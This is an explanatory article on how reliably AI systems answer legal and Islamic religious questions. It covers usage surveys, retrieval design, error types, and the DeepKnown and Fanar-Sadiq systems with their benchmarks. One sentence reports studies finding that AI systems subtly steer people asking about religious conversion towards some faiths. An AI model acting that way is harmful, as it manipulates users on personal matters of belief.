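# Reliability of AI advice on religious and legal questions

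## What these systems do and what counts as an error

Question-answering systems for law and religion take a question in everyday language and return a written answer, usually with references to statutes, court decisions, scripture or scholars' rulings. Nearly all recent ones use a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. Many people type their question into a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT. Others use a product designed to answer from a collection of texts that its operator has checked. Legal publishers sell such products to lawyers. For Muslims, the examples in *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) include a UAE Fatwa Council chatbot with a fixed corpus and Dubai's "Virtual Ifta", which answered only a fixed set of common questions.

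A tenant who has moved out might want to know whether her landlord may keep the deposit, and a Muslim about to buy a car might want to know whether his religion permits the loan on offer. Both would like a yes or no, and both will probably act on the answer. The tenant may give up the money or go to court, and the buyer may accept the loan or turn it down.

### Who asks

Clio's *2026 Legal Trends Report* (2026) found that 24% of US adults have used AI to answer a legal question, another 40% would consider it, and 46% of consumers would consult AI before contacting a lawyer. Clio sells software to law firms, so it has some interest in telling them that their clients are changing. Davies (2026) repeated the figures in a Newsweek article, *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill*. He is a criminal defence attorney in Kansas, and clients sometimes send him 20 pages of AI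 research when they have one question. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) found that 51% of US adults did not use chatbots in February 2026. If both surveys are right, roughly half of chatbot users have asked one a legal question, though Clio's wording covers AI in general and the two samples differ.

The British charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab asked a narrower question in a survey of 3,287 people between December 2025 and January 2026. They recruited respondents through Prolific, an online panel whose members are probably more at ease with chatbots than the general public. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 1,428 respondents had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, and that 233 of them (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. Housing, employment, debt, consumer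 and family problems were common subjects, so the tenant with the lost deposit is a typical user. Legal aid largely does not cover these problems, according to JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026).

People's reasons for asking AI are mostly practical. In a survey of 2,000 people by the comparison website Uswitch, 39% said they would consider asking AI instead of a solicitor (Rose, 2026, *Many consumers willing to ask AI instead of a solicitor*). Uswitch also asked why people would choose AI over a professional. Speed, round-the-clock availability and price each drew a little over 40%, and 21% mentioned not wanting to feel embarrassed or judged. In Hyphen's *AI has ‘revolutionised’ Islamic learning. Is it coming for scholars next?* (2025), a hospital administrator in Leeds gave much the same reason for religious questions, saying he would rather ask ChatGPT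 than "pester a shaikh or an imam".

There is less data on religious use. The polling firm Barna surveyed 1,514 US adults online in November 2025 and found that about one-third of practising Christians had turned to AI for spiritual guidance or questions about the Bible in the past month. Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) reports that about 30% of all adults agreed that spiritual advice from AI is just as trustworthy as a pastor's, while 74% were concerned about AI misinterpreting scripture, so some must hold both views. A member of Singapore's parliament asked how far Muslims there use generative AI for religious instruction, but the reply from the Ministry of Culture, Community and Youth, *Use of Generative AI by Muslims in Singapore* (2026), contains no figures.

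Little of this evidence measures the use of verified collections. JUSTICE asked about general-purpose chatbots, and Clio's *2025 Legal Trends Report* (2025) assumes that consumers mostly use tools like ChatGPT.

### From question to cited answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual way to base a model's answers on a collection of texts. The system searches the collection, then has the model write an answer from the passages found. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, which summarises 2024 tests of legal products, points out that any step in this process can introduce an error.

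Before anyone asks a question, software splits the texts into passages, such as a section of a statute, a few paragraphs of a judgment, a verse with its commentary, or a single fatwa. If a passage is too short, it may contain a rule but not the exception two sections later, and the user may get only the rule. Passages can also be too long. Mouhoub (2026), in *Islamic Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, notes that retrieving a whole chapter is inadequate when the answer needs one precise verse.

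The system then searches the passages in one of two main ways. A keyword search scores each passage by the words it shares with the question. The standard formula, BM25, gives rare words more weight than common ones, adds less to the score each time a word is repeated, and adjusts for passage length. A search by meaning uses a second model to turn every passage, and then the question, into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system compares the question's list q with each passage's list p, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them, (q · p) / (|q| |p|), and keeps the passages with the highest values.

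Suppose the tenant types that her landlord "won't give my money back because of a stain". A keyword search could easily miss the statute on deposits, which may contain none of those words. A search by meaning will probably find deposit rules, but it will rank those of the neighbouring jurisdiction just as highly, since legislatures often write such rules in nearly the same terms. (Operators can filter passages by place and date to prevent this.) The car buyer's wording differs even more from that of his sources. He asks about a dealer's finance plan in modern English or dialectal Arabic, while the sources are in Classical Arabic and may express the idea through older or indirect phrasing. But if he quotes half a verse and wants the rest, the search needs to match his exact words. Mouhoub therefore finds combining both searches attractive for Islamic questions.

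The system then assembles a prompt containing the question, the best few passages, each with a label, and an instruction to answer only from these passages and cite the label after each claim. The model writes its reply from this prompt. An answer is grounded if the retrieved passages support every claim in it. The process doesn't guarantee a grounded answer, because the instruction is only text in the prompt and the model can fill gaps in the passages with what it learned in training.

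Citations need separate attention because a language model generates them word by word, just as it generates the rest of the text. Mouhoub argues that language models are weak at exact references because they optimise for plausible continuation, not for consistency with a database. He proposes a separate component to check that each cited verse or hadith exists and supports the claim. A program can check that a source exists with a simple look-up, but checking that it supports the claim requires a judgement about meaning, which is much harder to automate.

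### What makes an answer right

The answer for the tenant depends first on where the flat is, since rules on deposits differ between countries and often between the states of one country. Legislatures amend statutes and courts overrule earlier decisions, so the system also needs the law in force on the date that counts for her tenancy. Sources differ in rank too, so a statute outweighs a ministry's leaflet about it, and a higher court's reading binds the courts below. As Stanford HAI's researchers observe, judges build up much of the law over time by writing opinions, so there may be no single document that settles the matter.

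When a religious answer quotes a canonical text, the wording has to be exact. Communities can differ even over what belongs to the canon. Catholic Bibles, for example, contain books that most Protestant Bibles leave out. Most of the technical research on religious answers concerns Islam, in which the hadith, reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did, rank below the Qur'an. A hadith normally has two parts, a chain of transmitters and a text, and scholars grade its authenticity partly by how reliable its transmitters were. A system that quotes a weak hadith perfectly but omits the grade can still mislead, because, as Mouhoub puts it, "source metadata and authenticity are part of the answer".

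Scholars derive rulings on questions like the car loan from these sources through a form of reasoning called fiqh, or Islamic jurisprudence. Sunni Muslims have four main schools of law (each a madhhab): Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali. The schools may give different answers to a practical question, and each answer can be correct within its school. A fatwa is a qualified scholar's ruling in reply to a question, and it depends on context. For the loan, a scholar would presumably want to know the terms, the purpose and what other options the buyer has.

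A supreme court can settle a legal disagreement about deposits for its jurisdiction, but no court has authority over all the schools of Islamic law. A system that gives only the "best" answer where the schools disagree has therefore made an error, even if everything it says is true of some school. Such disagreement seems to make AI answers less reliable in practice. In *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research*, Akbar, Hussain and colleagues (2026) put open-ended questions to six AI systems and found them most reliable where scholars broadly agree, and substantially worse on fiqh and on questions where the schools diverge. The study is small. The researchers wrote fifty questions but based their conclusions on the half for which they had complete responses.

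### How answers go wrong

Researchers call most of these failures hallucinations, meaning statements that are false or that the cited or retrieved source does not support. They disagree about exactly what counts, and the term covers mistakes that users would encounter in quite different ways. The legal examples from Stanford HAI below date from 2024, and the products have changed since, so the examples illustrate the kinds of error but not how often each occurs today.

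The crudest error is inventing a source. GPT-4, a general-purpose model, produced a statutory provision that does not exist. The religious equivalent is a made-up narration attributed to a canonical hadith collection, which a believer may mistake for the Prophet's words. A related error is misquotation, which attributes made-up words to a real source. For example, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research attributed a statement to the US Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure that does not appear in them.

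A misgrounded answer cites a real source that does not support the claim. Stanford HAI's researchers use the term for cases where the answer describes the law correctly, and they think this may be more harmful than outright invention because the reference looks authoritative. Mouhoub describes a version in which a system uses a verse about one situation to justify a ruling in another, without explaining the reasoning that would connect them.

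Sometimes the source is real and the summary accurate, but the rule does not apply to the case. Lexis+ AI presented the "undue burden" test as current US law on abortion restrictions, although the Supreme Court had overruled it in *Dobbs* in 2022. The rule may also come from another state, as in Davies's example of a chatbot that offers a promising Tennessee ruling to somebody facing a charge in Kansas.

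An answer may also present one view as the only view, for instance by merging Hanafi and Shafi'i rulings and calling the result consensus. The car buyer would get such an answer if a system told him one council's opinion on loans was the position of Islam. Many answers taken together can also favour one view, even if no single answer is false. Studies described in Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) found that AI systems subtly steer people who ask about conversion towards some faiths and away from others.

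The last kind of error is a confident answer when no answer is available. Stanford HAI's researchers asked Ask Practical Law AI why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the US Supreme Court's same-sex marriage case. She had joined the majority, but the system gave her views on international copyright as the reason for her dissent. A correct answer to this false-premise question would have rejected the premise. The researchers add that the products they tested generally handled such questions well. When the premise is sound but the collection has nothing on the point, the right response is abstention, which means declining to answer for lack of evidence.

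### Why the person asking seldom notices

Davies describes a careful layperson who looks up a cited case, finds it on the court's website and feels reassured. This check catches only invented sources. To catch a misgrounded citation, the layperson would have to read the judgment closely, and to catch an overruled one, they would have to know about a later decision that the answer leaves out. Religious references can be even harder to check. Akbar and colleagues found incomplete hadith references and missing scholarly attribution in all six systems, and a reader can hardly verify a reference that lacks the collection or the number. Yet 29% of respondents in the Uswitch survey gave easy verification as one reason to use AI.

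Other gaps cannot be seen in the text. Davies imagines a business owner who asks whether a late shipment lets her cancel a supply contract. The chatbot points to the right paragraph, but she has not mentioned an email in which she agreed to wait another week, because she does not know that it matters. That email could change the advice. The framing of a question can have a similar effect. Someone who asks how to get a charge dismissed may hear little about the evidence that a prosecutor could bring.

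In the Uswitch survey, nearly a quarter of those who had taken advice from AI, on any subject, said that it had turned out wrong and caused a real problem. That figure can include only the mistakes people noticed. Robert (2026), in *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work*, describes an employment lawyer in Ontario whose clients want to bring legally invalid claims against managers or co-workers because of AI answers, and an Ohio firm whose clients hold to the outcome AI led them to expect even when their lawyers advise otherwise. Those clients had reached a lawyer, but the tenant who gives up after AI wrongly tells her that her landlord is within his rights does not appear in any records. Religious errors may stay hidden longer, since no court will cancel the car buyer's loan for being religiously impermissible.

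### Information, advice and rulings

Lawyers and consumer bodies commonly distinguish legal information, such as what a deposit is for or how a tenant can dispute a deduction, from legal advice, such as whether a particular tenant should sue given her lease and circumstances. Rose quotes Uswitch's spokesman as saying that a chatbot responds to what the user has typed, whereas a solicitor is trained to ask about details that could change the legal position.

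Muslims already have a similar distinction between learning what the schools hold and receiving a fatwa. *Is it permissible to ask religious questions to artificial intelligence?*, from the question-and-answer site Questions on Islam, permits asking AI in order to learn but not acting on its answers as if they were a fatwa. The site is not a recognised authority. *Can Muslims Use ChatGPT for Fiqh Questions?*, by the American imam Siddiqi (2026), likewise accepts ChatGPT as a research and learning tool but not as a mufti, the scholar who issues fatwas.

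The distinction is clear in principle, but people do not phrase their questions to fit it. The tenant asks about *her* deposit and the buyer about *this* loan, and both will read a general statement as a ruling on their own case. Systems also do not reliably refer such people to someone qualified. In Clio's 2025 survey of 1,000 US adults, half of those who had used AI for a legal question got it answered, and just over a quarter were told to contact a lawyer. In a 2026 review, the Legal Services Board, which oversees legal services in England and Wales, found almost no standards written specifically for consumer-facing AI legal tools. Of the standards that do exist, 58% are unenforceable guidance, and referring users to regulated or specialist help is among the areas with the weakest protection, according to the Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services*.

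## How answers are kept within a verified collection

A language model may not follow the instructions in its prompt, so some operators use ordinary software to control what the model reads and, for certain questions, what it can return. DeepKnown, which answers questions about Chinese official documents, filters out rules that do not apply, then ranks the rest. Fanar-Sadiq, an Islamic question-answering system from Qatar, classifies each question, then sends it to a search, a database look-up or a calculator.

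### DeepKnown and the problem of near-identical rules

A clerk at a public-service window in China may have to say on the spot whether a firm qualifies for a talent subsidy and when the deadline falls. The answer is in one article of one document among tens of thousands issued by national, provincial and municipal bodies. The applicant will treat the clerk's answer as official, and may need an administrative proceeding to undo the consequences of a mistake. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents*, describe DeepKnown as a system for such clerks and for the consultants and caseworkers who write formal replies. Their company, Beijing Caizhi Technology, sells it. The current version went live on 1 January 2026. By mid-April it handled roughly 100,000 calls (requests to the software, not necessarily separate questions) per workday,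 and by 7 September it had 1,126 registered users.

The main difficulty is that an old rule and its replacement often share almost every word. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, give the example of Article 219 of the French tax code. The article kept the same number while the standard rate of corporate income tax it set fell from 33⅓% in 2018 to 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022.

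A search by meaning can hardly distinguish the old version of a passage from a nearly identical new one. If every embedding has length 1, the cosine score of a passage is q · p, where q is the embedding of the question and p is the embedding of the passage. The scores of the old version p₁ and the new version p₂ then differ by q · (p₁ − p₂), which cannot exceed |p₁ − p₂|, the distance between the two embeddings. When that distance is small, no wording of the question can make the scores differ much.

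The small remaining difference between versions does not show which one is valid. A repeal does not change the text of the repealed rule and is recorded only in a later document or in the publisher's records. Parallel measures from neighbouring cities cause the same problem. Keyword search does not help much either, because someone asking for a tax rate does not know the number to search for.

### Fields and filters

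DeepKnown handles validity when a document enters the collection. A model, with human review, extracts the document's issuer, number, type, and dates of promulgation and effect. It also links the document to any version it replaces and records the region, period, and class of people or organisations that the rule covers. The software stores these details in typed fields, each limited to one kind of data, such as a date or a region, so that a program can compare them exactly. It splits documents between articles rather than after a fixed number of words, so no passage combines two articles with different effective dates.

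The filter keeps a passage only if its rule was in force on the date the question concerns, covers the region involved and applies to the applicant. The system then ranks the remaining passages by similarity to the question.

A filter removes a repealed rule whatever its similarity score. A simpler design would keep every passage in the ranking and give a bonus to those whose fields match. Suppose a repealed rule scores 0.86 for similarity and its successor 0.82, and being in force earns a bonus of 0.03. The repealed rule would still rank first, with 0.86 against 0.85. A larger bonus would fix this case, but Wang and colleagues argue that no fixed bonus can work in every case.

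They also considered writing the history into the text itself, with a line such as "superseded by" and the name of the newer document. The model would then have to follow that line even when the old passage matched the question better, and models do this less reliably when the prompt is long or contains distracting passages. The operator also usually learns that a rule has lapsed after the old document is in the collection, and would have to recompute embeddings for the whole family of versions each time. With a separate field, the operator updates one link.

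Filtering has a serious drawback: if the extraction step records the wrong expiry date, the filter discards the right document and no later step can recover it. DeepKnown reduces this risk by letting a field exclude a document only when the system's confidence in the extracted value exceeds a threshold. Below that threshold, the field only affects the ranking. If the filters leave too few documents, the system also relaxes them one at a time in a fixed order. This carries its own risk, since a search that ignores region can return a neighbouring city's rule.

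Before the model writes an answer, DeepKnown therefore tests whether the remaining passages meet the question's requirements for version and scope. If they don't, it abstains and shows the user which information is missing. The test is based on the filtered passages, not on the model's own estimate of whether it has enough information. (Other developers train the model itself to abstain.) Each claim in the finished answer has a marker pointing to the clause that supports it, and a fixed notice at the top directs readers to the original text.

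### How much a date filter helps

DeepKnown's evaluation does not isolate the effect of its filters, but two European tests come closer. Cymbler and colleagues collected 32,436 versions of articles from French tax law and wrote 209 questions whose answers depend on the version in force at a stated date. They tested eleven models, which on average gave both the right article and figure for 3.0% of questions from memory, and for 2.7% when given the current text of the right article. When a search over all versions found the article and the software then picked the version by date, the average rose to 98.3%.

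The low figures are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers chose the questions to be hard. They dropped any question that a model had answered from memory in trial runs, and they checked that the current text lacked the correct figure, which was true for all but one of the 209 questions. The high figure is more informative because it shows that the software almost always chooses the right version once it has the dated versions and a date to select by. Most of the few remaining errors came from failing to find the right article, a task made easier because 84% of the questions contained the article number.

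*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) uses 312 test questions about German statutes. A language model wrote the questions, and legal experts accepted fewer than half of those it produced. One concerns a tenant who objected by email in February 2025 to the termination of his lease. The German civil code used to require such an objection in writing, with a handwritten signature, but since 1 January 2025 an email has been enough. A system using the old text would wrongly answer that his objection was invalid.

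In the filtered systems, a program extracts the date from the question and removes every provision that was not in force on that date. One of these systems then searches the remaining provisions by meaning. The table shows that system's share of correct outcomes, as judged by a second model, on questions that depend on a single provision. The first two rows cover law that changed after the models were trained, and the other three cover older law that still governs the case.

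| Model | No retrieval | Web search | Date filter, then search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 (new law) | 40.0% | 47.0% | 83.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (new law) | 24.3% | 63.5% | 87.0% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 (old law) | 49.6% | 46.9% | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (old law) | 35.4% | 63.7% | 78.8% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 (old law) | 37.2% | 39.8% | 50.4% |

Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a model without retrieval could get about half of those right by guessing. Web search helped some models a lot and others hardly at all. It worked much better on recent cases than on older ones, presumably because the web mostly shows the current law. When Prior and colleagues removed the date filter for some of the questions, accuracy dropped substantially, but they do not say by how much. DeepSeek's result suggests that the filter is not enough on its own, since the model still has to identify the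 right statute and apply it.

The same approach seems to work outside the law. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) describes a system that tracks document versions and the changes between them. On 100 questions about 34 technical documents that exist in several versions, it answered 90% correctly, compared with 58% for plain retrieval.

### DeepKnown against a hosted service

An operator can avoid building all this by uploading documents to a hosted retrieval service. Wang and colleagues compared DeepKnown with one such service, Google's Gemini File Search, using the same 200 questions and the same collection of about 73,000 documents for both. GPT-5.5 scored each answer by the share of expected points it covered. Its input was the question, the list of expected points and the first 1,500 characters of the answer, with no label identifying the system. A separate rule gave zero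 to any answer that was empty or had no citation.

DeepKnown scored 97.7 out of 100 and the hosted service 88.1. The 95% confidence interval for the gap of 9.6 points runs from 5.7 to 13.8, so chance in the choice of questions is an unlikely explanation. The gap appeared for all three types of question:

| Question type | Number | DeepKnown | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (one provision) | 106 | 99.0 | 91.1 |
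| Complex (several conditions or documents) | 81 | 96.8 | 86.6 |
| Partial (documents support only part of an answer) | 13 | 92.3 | 73.1 |

The hosted service scored zero on 15 questions, while DeepKnown never scored zero. Six of the 15 answers were blank, two had no citation, and the other seven were wrong despite citing 13 documents on average. In two of those seven cases, for example, a clerk would have had no reason to doubt the answer. The service put the allowance that Shenzhen's Longhua District pays a full-time doctoral graduate of a top-500 university at 80,000 yuan, but the figure in the source is 200,000. It also gave the weights of two kinds of housing project in a subsidy formula as 80% each, but the weights in the rule are 30% and 10%.

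The filters may not account for the whole gap. Each question is worth half a point of the total, so the hosted service lost 4 points for its eight blank or uncited answers and 3.5 for its seven wrong ones. Blank answers are a problem for a clerk with somebody waiting, but they are not evidence that the service confused an old rule with a new one. It is also unclear how many of the seven wrong answers came from a repealed or misplaced rule. The two systems also use different models, indexes, document processing and answer templates. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the comparison as the one an operator faces when choosing between the two.

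Wang and colleagues also added no rules about version or scope to the hosted service, though it has filters they could have used. According to Google's product documentation, *File search*, operators can label each file, for example by author or year, and restrict a search to files with given labels. An operator could also label files by region and expiry date. Someone would still have to work out which document replaced which, and that is most of the work, but a labelled version of the hosted service might well have come closer to DeepKnown.

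The sellers of the winning system also designed the test. They wrote the questions with AI assistance, and their business side decided what counts as in force and within scope. However, they drew the 200 questions at random by a rule that did not depend on either system's scores, and they published the questions, answers and scores so anyone can regrade the answers.

A larger limitation is that every question had a source document in the collection. The 200 questions compared were drawn from the 420 answerable ones in the published benchmark of 460. The comparison therefore measures how well DeepKnown answers when an answer exists, but not how often the evidence test stops it when the collection has none, which is arguably the test's most important job. The closest evidence on this comes from the 13 partial questions. DeepKnown got full credit on 11 of them and the hosted service on 6, but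 13 questions are too few to support a firm conclusion.

### Fanar-Sadiq and the choice of tool

The Qatar Computing Research Institute developed Fanar-Sadiq, which the websites IslamWeb and IslamOnline use. In *Fanar-Sadiq*, Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues (2026) argue that retrieving passages and writing an answer from them is the wrong method for many religious questions. Someone who asks for verse 2:255 of the Qur'an wants the exact words, a family dividing an estate needs arithmetic, and someone offered a car loan needs something closer to an essay, with evidence and conditions.

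The system sorts questions into nine kinds: rulings in Islamic law, passages of the Qur'an, general knowledge, greetings, alms calculations, inheritance calculations, supplications, calendar dates, and prayer times. A language model labels each question and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence is below 0.5 or the output is malformed, the software instead compares the question's embedding with those of stored examples and chooses the closest kind.

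On about 700 real queries, this router chose the right kind 90.1% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini, given only instructions, reached 89.3% and 89.7%, so the more elaborate design got three to six more queries right. The true error rate may be somewhat higher than one in ten, because the researchers discarded queries that all three annotators labeled differently, which were probably the ambiguous ones.

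The effect of a routing error depends on the question. If the router treats a question of Islamic law as general knowledge, the user still gets an answer from retrieved texts. But if it treats an inheritance case as a question of law, a language model rather than the calculator does the arithmetic.

In the general Fanar chatbot, another classifier first decides whether a question is about Islam. In a test on about 1,700 queries, it had a recall of 92.4%, so roughly one Islamic question in thirteen went to a general assistant instead. If the two kinds of error are independent, about 83% of Islamic questions (0.924 × 0.901) reach the right tool.

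### Exact words from a database

For a request such as "2:255", the software checks that the chapter and verse exist, copies the Arabic text from a database and adds a link. It also accepts chapter names and phrases like "last 3 verses of Al-Baqarah". The language model does not generate the text, so it cannot introduce errors into the wording. For supplications, a model helps choose the occasion, such as entering a house, and the software returns the stored Arabic text, translation and reference unchanged.

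A model translates questions about the Qur'an's structure, such as how many verses a chapter has, into database queries. When the prompt included five sample queries, the model retrieved the right verses for all 62 test requests and the right number for 70 of 74 counting questions. Without samples, it got 57 of the 74 right. The database counts correctly, but if the model mistranslates a question, the user gets the answer to a different question.

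A longer answer may quote scripture in the middle of an explanation, where the model writes the words itself. *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a report on the wider platform, describes a check for this case. After the model writes its answer, the software looks for text that resembles the Qur'an, finds the matching verse and replaces the model's wording with the verified text. This should remove most misquotations. But the match is approximate and the Qur'an repeats some phrases in several places, so the check could conceivably insert accurate words from the wrong verse. The safeguard is weaker for hadith. A separate tool searches more than 51,000 hadith and compares their wording, but the researchers list better validation of hadith quotations as future work.

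The car buyer's question would go to the tool for rulings. By default, the tool retrieves up to 12 documents and instructs the model to state its assumptions, separate the ruling from the evidence, and tag each piece of evidence with its source. The instructions rank the Qur'an first, followed by sound hadith, scholarly consensus and reasoning by analogy. Software then links each tag to the document it names. This prevents invented sources, but answers can still be misgrounded. Here Fanar-Sadiq is close to ordinary RAG and shares most of its weaknesses. Its collection includes contemporary fatwas and scholarly articles as well as scripture and classical works, so a grounded answer may rest on sources of very different authority.

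### Calculators for alms and inheritance

Zakat is the annual alms that Muslims owe on wealth above a threshold. Fanar-Sadiq uses a model to extract the amounts from the question, and a fixed program then works out the amount owed. For money, the program adds up cash, gold, silver, shares and business stock, subtracts debts, and calculates zakat as 2.5% of the remainder if it reaches the threshold. The program sets the threshold at the value of 85 grams of gold or 595 grams of silver, whichever is lower.

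That definition contains a religious judgement. If gold costs 100 a gram and silver costs 1, the gold threshold is 8,500 and the silver threshold is 595. The calculator uses the silver threshold, so it calculates that a woman with 5,000 in savings and 1,000 in debts owes 100 on the remaining 4,000. Under the gold threshold, she would owe nothing. Abbas and colleagues chose the lower threshold because some scholars prefer it as more beneficial to the poor. The program applies that choice consistently, but her own scholar may prefer the gold threshold.

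Inheritance suits a calculator even better, because Islamic law assigns many relatives a fixed fraction of the estate. The program first calculates each eligible heir's fixed share. It then divides whatever is left among relatives on the father's side in strict order of priority, with each son receiving twice as much as each daughter. Finally, it checks that the shares add up to the whole estate.

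They do not always do so. Suppose a woman dies and leaves a husband, two full sisters and no other heirs. A husband takes 1/2 when there are no children, and two full sisters take 2/3 between them. The total is 3/6 + 4/6 = 7/6, more than there is to divide. Jurists solve this by reducing every share in proportion, a procedure called 'awl. Each share is divided by the total of all the shares:

husband: (3/6) ÷ (7/6) = 3/7

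sisters: (4/6) ÷ (7/6) = 4/7, or 2/7 each

If the estate is worth 84,000, the original fractions would give the husband 42,000 and the two sisters 28,000 each, which adds up to 98,000. Each share is therefore reduced by one-seventh, so the husband receives 36,000 and each sister 24,000. A language model that applies the fractions but omits this reduction would produce a plausible answer that nobody could carry out.

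Some cases have no single answer because the schools of law disagree. One dispute is about whether a grandfather excludes the deceased's brothers and sisters. If a man's only heirs are his father's father and one full brother, the Hanafi school gives the grandfather the whole estate, whereas the majority view gives each of them half. If the estate is again 84,000, the brother receives either nothing or 42,000. For such disputes, the calculator returns both distributions, labels each with the school or group that holds it, and leaves the choice to the family and their advisers. This avoids presenting one view as the only view, at least for the disputes that the programmers knew about and included.

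To check the calculator, the researchers collected inheritance fatwas from IslamWeb, extracted the heirs and shares, and had GPT-5 compare them with the calculator's output. In the main run, 802 of 883 cases matched (90.8%). In a second run with a different set-up for extraction and judging, 747 of 884 matched (84.5%). The six-point difference seems to come from the measuring process rather than the calculator, which suggests that some mismatches in both runs are mistakes in reading the fatwas. The calculator's true accuracy could therefore be higher than either figure, but a specialist would need to check the mismatches by hand to confirm this.

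### Scores, use and approval

Abbas and colleagues tested Fanar-Sadiq on five public benchmarks. The table compares it with Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest of the other systems on average, and with Fanar-2-27B, a language model from the same institute, used without the tools.

| Benchmark | Fanar-Sadiq | Fanar model alone | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| IslamicFaithQA (short factual questions) | 65.4% | 48.2% | 56.6% |
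| FatwaQA (fatwa-style questions) | 65.1% | 44.5% | 67.0% |
| PalmX (Islamic culture, multiple choice) | 85.5% | 72.5% | 84.4% |
| IslamTrust (ethics, multiple choice) | 94.2% | 83.2% | 95.6% |
| QIAS (inheritance, multiple choice) | 72.2% | 63.5% | 94.5% |

The system's best result is its lead of almost nine points over Gemini on short factual questions, but Gemini had to answer from memory because the researchers gave the rival models no retrieval, tools or web access. The result supports looking things up over relying on memory, but it doesn't show whether Gemini would have done as well with a good search. Comparing the whole system with the Fanar model alone is probably a fairer test of the design, and the system leads on every benchmark by 9 to 21 points. Even so, GPT-4.1, which judged the two open-ended benchmarks, did not mark about a third of the system's answers on them as correct.

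The system scored more than 22 points below Gemini on inheritance questions, which is odd because it had an inheritance calculator and Gemini did not. The researchers think the multiple-choice format is the likely cause, because the system must match the calculator's list of shares to one of the printed options and can choose the wrong one. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The router may also send some questions elsewhere, or the model may misidentify the heirs. It would help to measure how often the calculator's shares were right before the system chose an option. For now, the benchmark shows that a correct calculator does not guarantee a correct final answer, and that a strong general model can do very well on inheritance without one.

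People have used Fanar-Sadiq about 1.9 million times in less than a year, through the chat interface and other software. Users rated 6,441 answers, about 0.3% of all uses, with a like or a dislike, and 77.4% of the ratings were likes. People who rate answers may differ from those who don't. More importantly, users seldom notice a wrong answer. The car buyer may like a reply because it is polite and quick, or because it permits the loan, and may dislike a correct reply that forbids it. The approval rate measures satisfaction, and it could stay the same if the rulings became less accurate.

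### What the safeguards leave open

A filter on version and scope keeps a repealed rule away from the model as long as the fields are correct. When a field is wrong, the system either abstains or answers from the next-best document, and the user cannot tell that the right document was in the collection. The filter also needs a date and place. The French and German test questions supplied a date, but people often leave it out. If the tenant with the lost deposit does not say when her lease began, the system must ask her or assume that today's law applies. If that assumption is wrong, the filter will exclude the law that does apply.

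Calculators also depend on their inputs. The husband in the example above receives 3/7 because his wife's sisters were full sisters. Two half-sisters on the mother's side would together take only 1/3, so the shares would no longer exceed the estate and he would keep his full half. A user who types "her two sisters" may not think to say which kind they are. If the model guesses wrong, the program will apply the rules correctly to the wrong heirs. A router can cause a similar error earlier by never calling the program.

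Verbatim look-up ensures that a verse is quoted accurately, but not that it is applied correctly. Verse 2:275 of the Qur'an permits trade and forbids riba, a term usually translated as usury or interest. A system could quote the verse accurately, pass every check described here, and still wrongly tell the car buyer that his finance plan is forbidden. Whether the plan is forbidden depends on the contract. Under some Islamic arrangements, the bank buys the car and resells it at a higher price in instalments, which many scholars count as trade.

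The evidence test and the citation markers also do not check the model's reasoning. They can show that applicable passages exist and that the reader can find them, but the model still has to read them correctly. In the German test, the two models that answered questions about new law with a date filter reached the correct outcome in 83% to 87% of cases, but the judge gave their legal reasoning full marks in only 46% to 51%.

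## Benchmark tests of legal answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers put to several systems under the same conditions. If they also know which passage holds each answer, they can often tell whether an error came from searching for the passage or from writing the answer.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) analysed the answers of eight systems, one statement at a time. The questions concern the GDPR (the European Union's data protection regulation), in English, and Luxembourg's civil code, in French. Each system combines a search method with a model. The two search methods are BM25, the standard keyword formula, and E5, which searches by meaning. The four models are Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8x7B, which anyone can download, and OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5. Every model received the ten passages its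 search ranked highest.

The 317 questions come from ClaimRAG-LAW, a benchmark that the same researchers describe in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026). GPT-4 wrote the questions and reference answers from the text of the laws, and one legal expert checked them. Such checking is necessary because language models can write inaccurate answers. In *Legal-DC* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026), annotators discarded 490 of the 4,800 questions a model had written about Chinese business law because the answers were inaccurate. A single expert will miss some mistakes, and estimating how many requires a second expert.

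### Splitting answers into claims

The program RefChecker uses GPT-4 to split each answer into claims, the smallest statements that someone could check separately. For example, there are two claims in "The GDPR sets the age at which children can consent to data processing at 16 and lets member states lower it to 13." RefChecker then compares each claim with a text and labels it entailed if it follows from the text, contradicted if the text rules it out, and neutral if the text does not settle it. Compared with the relevant GDPR article, "the age is 14 everywhere" would be contradicted. "Most websites ask for a parent's email address" may be true, but it would be neutral because the article does not address it.

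The main hallucination rate is a narrow measure because it counts a claim, whether neutral or contradicted, only if neither the reference answer nor any retrieved passage supports it. Das and colleagues found that when GPT-5 answered GDPR questions using keyword search, 49.6% of its claims matched the reference answer, 48.9% were supported only by the retrieved passages, and 1.5% were supported by neither. Many of the claims supported only by retrieved passages are probably true details that a short reference answer leaves out, but others may be real rules that do not fit the question.

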